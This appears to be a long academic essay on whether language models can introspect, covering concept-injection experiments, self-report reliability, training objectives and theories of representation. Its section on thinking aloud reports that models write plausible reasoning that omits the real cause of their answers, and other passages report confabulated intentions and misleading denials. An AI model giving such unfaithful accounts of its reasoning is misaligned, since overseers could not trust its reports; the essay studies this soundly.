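In 2024, He and colleagues described mechanistic interpretability as resting on three assumptions: that features are the basic units of a network, that its weights connect them into circuits, and that the same features and circuits appear in different models. Researchers have since become more cautious about all three. Sharkey and colleagues say that current ways of dividing a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Solinsky and Pakhomov, who rely on sparse autoencoders, accept that it takes human judgement to decide whether an autoencoder has found the network's real units.

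Claims about individual circuits have become narrower too. Yao and colleagues claim only that their circuit of 18 neurons and one head carries most of the information along one route. They say it is not the complete mechanism for agreement, since a second head and some neurons at the word "to" also carry grammatical number. They chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim that the circuit is the smallest or best possible.

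In a 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues distinguish researchers who still hope to understand a network completely from those who want tools for particular safety problems. They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and propose a common framework for judging claims about mechanisms.

Agreement is also an unusually easy case. Lasri and colleagues chose it because no model can do it reliably without information about number, so any model that succeeded had to contain that information. But a model can answer the popcorn story correctly by repeating the label, without keeping track of what the woman believes. Before looking in the activations for a representation of her belief, researchers would need to use behavioural experiments to find stories in which that shortcut and others like it give the wrong answer,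 and they would need a model that still answers those stories correctly.

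## Self-reports tested against internal states

Researchers could also ask the model how it arrived at "chocolate". It would probably reply that the woman can see only the label. This reply alone would be weak evidence, because the model could have learned it from human explanations.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and then describe its creative process. The model described brainstorming, picturing the animals on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times until it felt right. It had no way to read anything aloud. Human writers often describe their work this way, and Comșa and Shanahan think the model was imitating them.

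Post-training is a second reason to doubt self-reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model may truthfully call itself a transformer only because it learned the phrase. Post-training can also teach a model to deny having thoughts or internal states, so a denial is no more trustworthy than a claim to have them.

A good argument for using self-reports anyway is that researchers can check some of a model's reports against internal states they control. Researchers usually can't do this with people. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't put a known thought into a shopper's head, but someone with a model's weights can do something very close to that. They can set an internal state, ask the model about it, and repeat the trial without the state. If the model reports many such states accurately, its reports become some evidence about similar states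 that nobody has checked, just as we trust a thermometer after testing it at known temperatures. Even unreliable reports are useful once researchers know how often they are wrong.

### Predicting itself better than an outsider can

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can learn that fact in a way that an outsider can't. Binder and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning a model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own responses more accurately, so it seems to have used information that wasn't in the record of its behaviour.

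This may involve less self-knowledge than it seems. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say that the model could be simulating itself, a possibility Binder and colleagues accept. Similarly, someone asked for the ninth word of a song may sing it silently and count. They have an advantage over someone who doesn't know the song, but they haven't examined their memory of it.

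Song, Hu and Mahowald tested whether models have privileged access to their own knowledge of language. If a model introspects when asked which of two sentences is better, its answers should match its own probabilities for those sentences more closely than a very similar model's. Lindsey reports that they found no such effect beyond what similarity would explain. He interprets the two studies together as showing that a model has special access to what it has learned, but not that it is aware of its own processing.

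Some apparent successes don't require special access to internal states. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations while it read them. Given labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences much better than chance. But the sentences described good and bad behaviour, such as telling a baby that you love or hate her, and the labels largely followed that difference. When Singh and colleagues used shuffled data so that the labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always choosing the more common label.

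They found a similar problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who asked models to predict how a conflict between a stored fact (the capital of France is Paris) and a false statement in the prompt (it is Rome) would affect their own activations. For the stored fact, Gemma 3 27B predicted the correct category 48 per cent of the time. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", with no information about the conflict, was correct 57 per cent of the time.

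A study by Plunkett and colleagues avoids this problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly generated weights for their features, and the model could then report those weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, it couldn't have guessed them from the question or from human psychology. But it may have stored facts about itself during fine-tuning and repeated them later, rather than monitoring its decisions as they happened.

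### Putting a known concept into the model

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tests for something more immediate with a method called concept injection. To inject the concept of bread, he first needs a pattern of activations that stands for it. He gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activations in one layer just before the reply begins. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average:

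v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

The vector v should contain whatever is particular to bread. Lindsey then starts a conversation that doesn't mention bread. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into it and will do so on some trials, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. While the model processes this question, he adds the vector to its activations h in the same layer:

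h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. He starts adding the vector just before the words "Trial 1" and continues while the model writes its reply.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials, and it never claimed an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other seven Claude models did worse. The 20 per cent figure is for the layer and injection strength that worked best, so typical results would be lower.

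The failures varied with the strength of the injection. When it was weak, Claude usually denied detecting anything, though the concept sometimes affected its wording. After an injection of "ocean", it denied having an injected thought and added that the ocean was calm. When the injection was very strong, the concept dominated the response. After an injection of "dust", Claude described a speck of dust as if it could see one, and stronger injections produced garbled text.

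Lindsey tested simpler explanations. The vectors might have made Claude more likely to say "yes" to anything, but they didn't when he asked unrelated questions whose answer was no. Claude might also have claimed to detect a thought just so it could talk about bread, so he changed the prompt to let it discuss any concept even if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without describing injection, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. The ability therefore depends heavily on telling the model what to look for.

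### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence stays inside the network and doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
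- Metacognitive representation: before reporting the state, the model has registered something about it internally, such as that it is out of place.

A report that meets the second criterion is grounded. Concept injection tests this directly, because the experimenter changes the state and sees whether the report changes. The rule about word order is meant to ensure internality. In one reply, Claude first denied an injected thought, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only afterwards claimed to detect amphitheatres. Such replies didn't count, because Claude could have worked this out by reading its own sentence.

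The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation made "love" the most likely word to end the sentence. This reply is true, grounded and internal, but the model had not registered a thought about love before it produced the word. Lindsey's question, whether there is an injected thought, partly avoids this problem because adding a bread vector doesn't obviously make "yes" the most likely answer. He accepts that this is only indirect evidence.

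In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually replied that it was an accident. But when he had injected the bread vector while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced word had no similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

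This is good evidence of grounding, since Claude's claim depended on an internal state in a sensible way. But the claim was false, because Claude hadn't chosen the word. Grounding isn't enough to make a report accurate, because the state it depends on can itself be wrong.

### Detecting something without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Without an injection, neither model reported an injected thought, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With an injection in the best layer, Qwen reported one in 54 per cent of its usable replies and Llama in 32 per cent. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

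When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it, as when someone says "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

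They supported this with three further experiments. First, they forced Qwen to say the injected word, such as "Bread", when it acknowledged the instructions. Qwen then named the word correctly up to 18 percentage points more often and detected the injection up to 11 points more often. Second, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen claimed an injected thought about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in later layers. Third, they measured how far into its reply Qwen made its guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and right ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

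The second experiment suggests a different reading of Lindsey's 20 per cent. The bread vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread, and Lindsey kept adding it while Claude wrote. Some of Claude's correct answers may therefore combine a real detection, which still needs explaining, with a tendency to say "bread".

Some of the detection of injected thoughts isn't introspection. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen other questions whose answer should have been no. At one setting where it often detected injections, it answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. In some layers, it reported injected thoughts of its own clearly more often than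 it answered yes to any of these questions, and Lederman and Mahowald think the results in those layers need explaining.

### How a model comes to report an injected thought

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injected thoughts. They compared the finished assistant with its base model, which reported an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. The ability to tell whether a thought had been injected came from post-training.

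Macar and colleagues could test OLMo after each stage of post-training, because its developers publish a checkpoint from each one. After training on examples of good replies, OLMo still claimed an injected thought more often when there was none than when there was one. It first became able to tell the difference after the next stage, which used pairs of replies and made the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. When Macar and colleagues ran this stage themselves, the model claimed an injected thought 14 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. When they trained it on the better replies alone, it claimed one 14 points more often when there was none. So although post-training can produce misleading self-descriptions, one kind of it also seems to produce the ability that makes some reports informative.

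The team then traced the detection to two groups of features. "Gate" features make the model answer "no", and are most active when no concept has been injected. "Evidence carriers", which are in earlier layers, suppress the gates and respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of topic. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and detection does not depend on any small set of them.

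Interventions support this account. Restoring the gates' normal activity during an injection reduced detection from about 40 to 10 per cent. Lowering their activity to the level seen during injections, when nothing had been injected, made the model report an injected thought up to 25 per cent of the time. So the gates help cause the report, and the report is false when something other than an injection lowers their activity.

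Macar and colleagues also found that the refusal behaviour learned in post-training hides much of the ability. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusal, detection rose sharply, while false alarms rose much less. The table gives the percentages from this and the other injection experiments.

| Model | Claimed an injected thought when there was one | Claimed one and named it correctly | Claimed one when there was none |
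|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, weak injection | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B without refusal, weak injection | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3 |

The rows aren't a ranking of the models, because the figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and leave out incoherent replies, and Gemma's detection rate rises to about 39 per cent with a stronger injection.

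In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a model a text with ten labelled positions, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which. They scored only the first token of the answer, so they didn't need another model to grade free-form replies, and the model couldn't take a hint from its own writing. Guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. Three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters averaged 54, 44 and 66 per cent. These figures are inflated because the team used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The models also reported injections that hadn't happened. With the labels in one shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B named a position in 87 per cent of the runs that had no injection.

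Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads in each model that affect whether it reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer that help select the position. To test this, they combined activations from two runs so that the first group behaved as if the concept were at one position and the second group as if it were at another. The models named the second group's position in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the first group's in 3 to 5 per cent.

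This result is compatible with the study of Gemma 3 27B, where removing whole layers of attention hardly affected detection, because the tasks differ. To name a position, the model has to use attention to carry information from that position to the end of the prompt. Both studies found one mechanism that controls whether the model reports anything and another that determines what it reports, which agrees with the behaviour of Qwen and Llama.

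The two studies also help to explain why models detect some concepts and not others. In the position task, the concepts that models located well changed the model's activations only slightly more than other concepts did, but the relevant heads were better able to read the change. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues measured how directly each concept's vector promotes the word for that concept. Concepts with a more direct route to their word tended to be easier to detect, with a correlation of about 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues argued in July 2026 that the representations a model can put into words form a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness in which some information becomes available to many processes at once. If they are right that only some states can be put into words, accurate reports about those states would tell us little about the rest.

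### An injected thought, or just something odd?

In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection was also unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would have done as well as one that could detect a change to its activations. Singh and colleagues separated the two possibilities by adding trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote something strange in the prompt, for example that the model was obsessed with a certain concept and related everything to it.

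When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, they often called the strange prompt an injected thought. This is only weak evidence against introspection, since neither option was right. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose the injected thought too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed, although it had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used.

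They don't think a model's failure to identify the source of a thought shows that it can't introspect, because a person can be aware of a thought without knowing whether a remark prompted it. Success wouldn't be enough to show introspection either, because a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations passed some limit. For introspection in the strong sense, they want evidence that the model represents its own states as states, in addition to using them. They compare this to a program that can obtain a description of its own variables, whereas an ordinary program only uses their values.

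Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is itself a form of introspective access if the anomaly is inside the network and the report depends on it in the way that Lindsey's criteria require. They also have some evidence that odd text isn't enough. When they put the concept word at one of the ten positions instead of injecting the concept, the models rarely picked out the position. This doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because a single out-of-place word is much milder than an instruction to be obsessed.

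The disagreement is partly about words. Both sides can accept that some models detect some changes to their activations, and that the models tested so far often can't tell such a change from a strange prompt. The second point matters more for anyone who wants to use self-reports as evidence, because when a model reports an intrusive thought, the cause may be something in the conversation rather than a change to its activations.

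### Reports that bypass the state

An intervention can also cause a model to give a true report without the reported state playing any causal role. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker, as the models in a study by Betley and colleagues did. The training may have produced a tendency to take risks, which then caused the report. Or the training may have produced that tendency and, separately, made the model more likely to describe itself with words like "bold". The report would be true and would depend on the training in both cases, but it would be grounded only in the first.

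The naming part of concept injection is vulnerable to bypassing, because the bread vector can push the word "bread" directly into the reply. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett regard the detection part as the best existing test against bypassing, because a bread vector has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection.

Injections could also cause a model to claim an injected thought by generally pushing it towards "yes". Godet found that injections into Mistral 22B shifted its answers to absurd questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, about as much as its answer to the introspective question. Lindsey found nothing like this in Claude, and Macar and colleagues argue against it as a full explanation for Gemma. If a single direction in the activations represented "yes", a vector that pointed partly along it would cause detection, and the opposite vector would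 not. They took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the result in both directions. In 23 per cent of pairs, both directions caused the model to claim an injected thought, so a general push towards "yes" can't account for all of the effect, though it may account for part of it.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept only during the first part of a conversation and asked about it later, so any detection had to rely on what the network had retained. By default, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost never reported the injection. Its denials were also misleading, since its middle layers showed signs of detection. When the prompt included accurate information about how such a model might introspect, it reported the injection 40 per cent of the time.

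### What should count as introspection

Philosophers disagree about what introspection is, even in people. Some think we have a kind of inner sense, or form higher-order thoughts about our own states. Others think we work out our own states much as we do other people's, from behaviour and circumstances. Singh and colleagues have the first kind of view in mind when they ask for a representation of a state as a state.

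Comșa and Shanahan offer a "lightweight" definition that is closer to the second definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The account of the elephant poem does not meet this definition, since its most plausible cause is human writing.

They think a different report passes. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The model gives every token a score z, and divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

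P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If one token scores 2 points more than another, it is about 55 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 4 times as likely at 1.5. The model has no direct access to its temperature setting. Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly denied having a temperature when it was asked plainly. When Comșa and Shanahan told it that it had one, it correctly inferred from its own consistent replies that the temperature was low.

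This fails Lindsey's third criterion, because Gemini got the answer from text it had already written. Anyone who read the same text could have made the same inference, so it would also fail the test of privileged access. The lightweight definition is reasonable for people who think human self-knowledge works the same way, but it is too weak for a researcher who wants to learn something from a model's reports that its behaviour doesn't already show.

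Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that this approach leaves out what makes introspection special. Her first of three arguments is that introspection requires a persistent subject who has a state and then notices it. A diary in a novel may be full of introspection, even though no diarist exists who introspected. She thinks a language model's conversation has even less behind it, because each step is produced by a separate processing event, and these events may take place in different data centres.

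Her second argument is that genuine introspection can't be wrong about whose state it is. I may be mistaken about why I am anxious, but I can't notice anxiety by introspection and wonder whether it is someone else's. Gemini's estimate of its temperature allows this mistake, since it rests on text that could have come from another system. Her third argument is that the definition is too broad, because many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting. A laptop that reports its own temperature accurately would seem to satisfy it.

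The third argument is convincing against the lightweight definition but much less so against Lindsey's, which adds conditions that a laptop probably fails. Concept injection also weakens the second argument, because the injected state isn't in any text that an outsider could read. Yet Lederman and Mahowald's results unexpectedly support that argument. Injections in many layers made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself, which is a mistake about whose state it is. The first argument raises the question of whether a report could be about the network's states or the character's, which no injection experiment settles.

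### Thinking aloud

Psychologists sometimes ask people to think aloud while solving a problem, so that the study doesn't depend on what they remember afterwards. Reasoning models do something similar when they write out intermediate steps before answering, but those steps may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

A model's written steps are in one way better than a person's running commentary, because they go back into the network as input and can influence everything that follows. For example, a model that writes down a subtotal can use it later. What a person says while doing a sum may be only a by-product of doing it. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 was a different kind of report from written steps, because it came after the answer and couldn't have helped produce it.

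But Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that the steps a model writes out can misstate the causes of its answer. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on a new question and wrote a plausible argument for it that didn't mention the pattern. This result resembles that of the stocking study. Zou and colleagues cite the work as a reason to study the components that produce a report rather than trust the report.

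Lindsey has more direct evidence that text can omit what a network represents. He asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Opus 4.1's activations resembled the aquarium vector more when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to. The resemblance was gone by the last layer, so it had no effect on the copied sentence.

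To find out whether a model used a step it wrote, researchers have to change the step and see whether the answer changes. Agreement between the steps and the answer isn't enough, just as it wasn't for models' stated rules on ConceptARC. If a model writes that the woman can see only the label, researchers could edit this to say that she has already looked inside, and see whether its answer changes from "chocolate" to "popcorn". A change would show that the model was using the sentence. If the answer stays the same, the original sentence may have had no effect on it, or the model may have rejected the edit, as Claude usually disowned the word "bread" when Lindsey inserted it into Claude's response.

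## Whether training gives a system functions and its states a meaning

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Biologists say that hearts are for pumping, because animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring, which is why hearts still exist. The noise didn't help hearts persist. According to what philosophers call the selected-effects theory of function, a part's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why the part still exists.

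A language model's parts also have their form because of past success, since training repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce error. Some researchers use the training objective to predict where a model will fail, and others use it to argue that a state inside the model has a function and therefore a meaning. These claims need separate evidence, because the objective could predict failures very well even if none of the model's states had a meaning.

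### Predicting failures from the training objective

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) recommends predicting a language model's abilities from the task it was trained to do. Similar predictions can be made about animals from how they live. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later, while scrub jays, which are related to them, depend much less on buried food. Someone who knew only this could have predicted that nutcrackers would do better on tests of spatial memory, as they do.

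The approach comes from cognitive science. The first of David Marr's three levels of analysis, the computational level, concerns the problem a system solves. The psychologist John Anderson developed rational analysis, a method for working at this level. A researcher specifies the system's goal, its environment and the limits on its computing power, works out a good solution, and predicts that the system will behave roughly like that.

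McCoy and colleagues take a language model's goal to be predicting the next word, its environment to be internet text, and its limits to be those of a transformer. They expect problems when people use the model for something else. Human spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs, which is one reason people get backache. Similarly, a network that learned to predict text may have tendencies that interfere when someone asks it to do arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues predicted models would do better on tasks that are common in their training text, and on questions whose right answer is a probable piece of text. They expected the probability of the question to matter too, but less.

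The prediction about answers is surprising because many tasks have a single right answer that has nothing to do with probability. One such task is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cot" becomes "pbg" and "cat" becomes "png". Anyone who applies the rule backwards gets the right word, however odd the message. Bayes' rule shows why a text predictor might not:

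P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The probability of a message, given the code, is proportional to how well the message fits the code multiplied by how likely the message is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the fit is 1 for the right message and 0 for every other, so it makes no difference how likely the message is. But suppose a decoder is slightly unreliable about letters, and when it reads "pbg", the code for "cot", it gives "cot" a fit of 0.9 and "cat" a fit of 0.02. If "cat" is 100 times as likely as "cot" in this sentence, "cat" scores 0.02 × 100 = 2 and "cot" scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the decoder gets the word wrong. If the code had been "png", for "cat", the right word would have scored 90 and "cot" 0.02, a ratio of 4,500 to 1.

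Relying on what is probable makes sense for the task the network learned, because internet text is full of typing errors. Someone who reads that a cot purred should conclude that the writer meant a cat. The same habit can cause mistakes in decoding a cipher, where the sender may have intended to write something odd.

In 2023, GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct answer was probable text, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. When decoding a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, it was right 51 per cent of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent if it was improbable. When reversing the order of a series of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time for probable answers and 53 per cent for improbable ones. GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of a task. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift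 of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but with a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It seems to have filled in what it couldn't decode with likely English.

Reasoning models were an obvious next test because their developers train them to reason towards an answer as well as to predict text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), the same team tested OpenAI's o1 on ciphers, reversal and two other tasks. It did much better than earlier models, but still did better when the right answer was probable. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) examines models that decode ciphers step by step, writing out how they turn each letter into a number, shift it and turn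 it back. Writing out the steps helped strong models a great deal, though they were still far from perfect. It needn't remove the effect of probability, because if each step is a little unreliable, the probability of the final word can still influence the answer.

These models are now out of date, so we can't infer from their results how large the effect is in current ones. If a model decodes every cipher correctly, the effect can't appear in its accuracy, because there are no errors for probability to influence. Researchers would need to use harder tasks or compare how many steps the model takes to reach probable and improbable answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped when Beger and colleagues changed the notation of ARC puzzles, which is some evidence that the related effect of task familiarity persists.

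### What the objective leaves out

McCoy and colleagues suggest that we think of a model doing mathematics as a next-word predictor that someone is using for mathematics, rather than as a solver of mathematical problems. This view can easily lead to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but we don't describe a composer writing a symphony as merely reproducing. A training objective can likewise produce abilities that nobody specified. For example, if the training text contains many sums, learning to add is a good way to predict what comes after the equals sign.

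Post-training also changes the objective. McCoy and colleagues left it out because pretraining takes much longer and they guessed that pretraining shapes a model more. That was reasonable in 2023, but o1 improved so much that the later stages of training must matter a good deal, even if some of the improvement came from letting the model write out its steps.

None of this refutes McCoy and colleagues, who claim only that the objective leaves traces and say that it won't explain everything about a model. A model with these traces may still have general procedures. Millière and Buckner describe work by Lampinen and colleagues in which language models, like people, were more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion was believable. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found a circuit that models use for syllogisms on any subject, but that other parts of the network can override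 with knowledge about the world. Someone who looked only at the resulting errors might conclude that the model had no general rule.

### How a state can be wrong

We can predict that GPT-4 will write "cat" for "cot" without supposing that anything in GPT-4 means cat. Philosophers usually say that a state has a meaning only if it meets the information and use conditions and could also be wrong. In several networks, states that track grammatical number meet the first two conditions.

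When a frog sees a fly, the fly causes a neural state that makes the frog's tongue strike. The state seems to represent a fly, but sometimes a bee causes it. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents flies or bees, and the frog made no mistake about the bee. It could never make a mistake, because anything that caused the state would count as part of what the state represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recount another difficulty he raised. When someone sees a dog, the dog, the light reflected from it and the image on the retina all cause the resulting brain state, so causation alone doesn't single out the dog.

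Teleosemantics explains what a state represents by appealing to its history. Frogs have a state that makes them strike because it led earlier frogs to strike at flies, which fed them. Striking at bees did nothing to preserve the state. Its function is therefore to detect flies, and it misrepresents when a bee triggers it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* bases a signal's meaning on how the receiver responds to it. Monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Running into the trees is the right response to a leopard, so the first alarm means that there is a leopard, and it is false when there isn't one.

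A signal doesn't have to be right often to have a meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that an animal may be better off with many false alarms about predators, because missing a single predator could be fatal.

Selection doesn't always single out one meaning. Nearly every fly that a frog's ancestors ate was also a small dark moving thing, so selection could have favoured detecting either. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided once we treat theories of meaning as scientific theories. But a similar ambiguity matters a great deal for language models.

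### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. This Swampman behaves as the man would, and his brain works the same way, but nothing in it was selected for anything. According to classical teleosemantics, when he says he would like some coffee, he has no thought about coffee, a conclusion many people find hard to accept.

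David Papineau's best-known reply is that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs actually are, not an analysis of our everyday concept of belief. He compares it to the discovery that water is H₂O. Being able to imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of something else doesn't refute the chemistry. I think this is a good reply as long as Swampman remains imaginary. If we met real systems that behaved as we do but lacked our kind of history, we would have to ask whether meaning requires selection or animals just happened to get it that way. Language models raise this question more sharply than anything that existed in 1987, though they differ from Swampman in having been trained.

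In Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, as Landau and Keren explain, Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he deals with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. If learning is enough, a model doesn't need ancestors for its states to have content, and the question is what its training selected for.

The theory also implies that two networks with identical weights could differ in what their states mean, if one got its weights through training and the other by accident. This is awkward for people who study finished networks, because they could never find the difference by examining the weights.

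### What training selects for

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes how Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read the locations of landmarks from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models. The rival accounts of language models are easiest to compare by asking whether a state that carries information about the Eiffel Tower's location also represents that location.

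Coelho Mollo and Millière (first posted 2023, revised 2026) argue that it can. The network has only processed text about the tower, but most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, and their thoughts about it are still about uranium. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also treats this indirect connection as no great obstacle. The harder question is whether a state can have a function that concerns the world when training only rewarded the network for producing text.

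For this, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. In their example, judges compare pairs of replies and pick the more factually accurate one. A common method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log σ(β [log (P(better) / P₀(better)) − log (P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

Here P is the probability that the model now gives to a reply, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable than it was and the rejected one less probable. A state that carries information about the tower's true location helps the model produce the replies that judges prefer, so training preserves or strengthens it. On this account, the state is there because it helped the model give true answers about the location. Its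 function is then to carry that information, and it misrepresents the location if it ever puts the tower in Rome.

They don't claim that such a model understands anything, and they think that giving a model a camera or a body would be neither necessary nor sufficient. A network that learned only to predict pixels might represent nothing but patterns of pixels.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the same theory and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the states of a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what people believe. In the example, the state would first represent which words occur with "Eiffel Tower" and, after fine-tuning, where people think the tower is.

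The formula partly supports this view, because the facts affect it only through the judges' choices. This usually makes no difference, because judges usually know the correct answer, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. But if a question asks for the world's largest desert, and most judges prefer "the Sahara" to the correct answer, Antarctica, training will favour whatever states help the model to say "the Sahara".

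This problem is worse than the frog's. A frog that strikes at a pellet goes hungry, so selection favoured frogs that detected real food, but a model that gives a false answer still gets its reward if the judge believes it. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) uses the frog to argue that models derive their connection to the world from the people who rate them. The paper also claims that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from great skill with words, but this depends on Cojocariu's view that grounding is a matter of an organism's lived experience, which the point about frogs doesn't require.

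Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that judges who check the facts reward accuracy, so a state that survives training by satisfying them survives because it is accurate. That seems right only if the judges are careful, so whether accuracy explains a state's survival would vary from subject to subject, even within one model. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas in which post-training emphasised accuracy.

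In some post-training, developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The outcome depends on whether the program works rather than on anyone's opinion, so "human beliefs" is a poor description of what that training selects for. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention systems that learn to control robots from images, language and records of movement. Some of the states in these systems persist because they help a movement to succeed, much as the frog's states did.

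Their argument that pretraining alone might be enough is more tentative. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on the moves of games of Othello. Its activations record whether each square holds the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When researchers changed a square in this record from the opponent's to the player's, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

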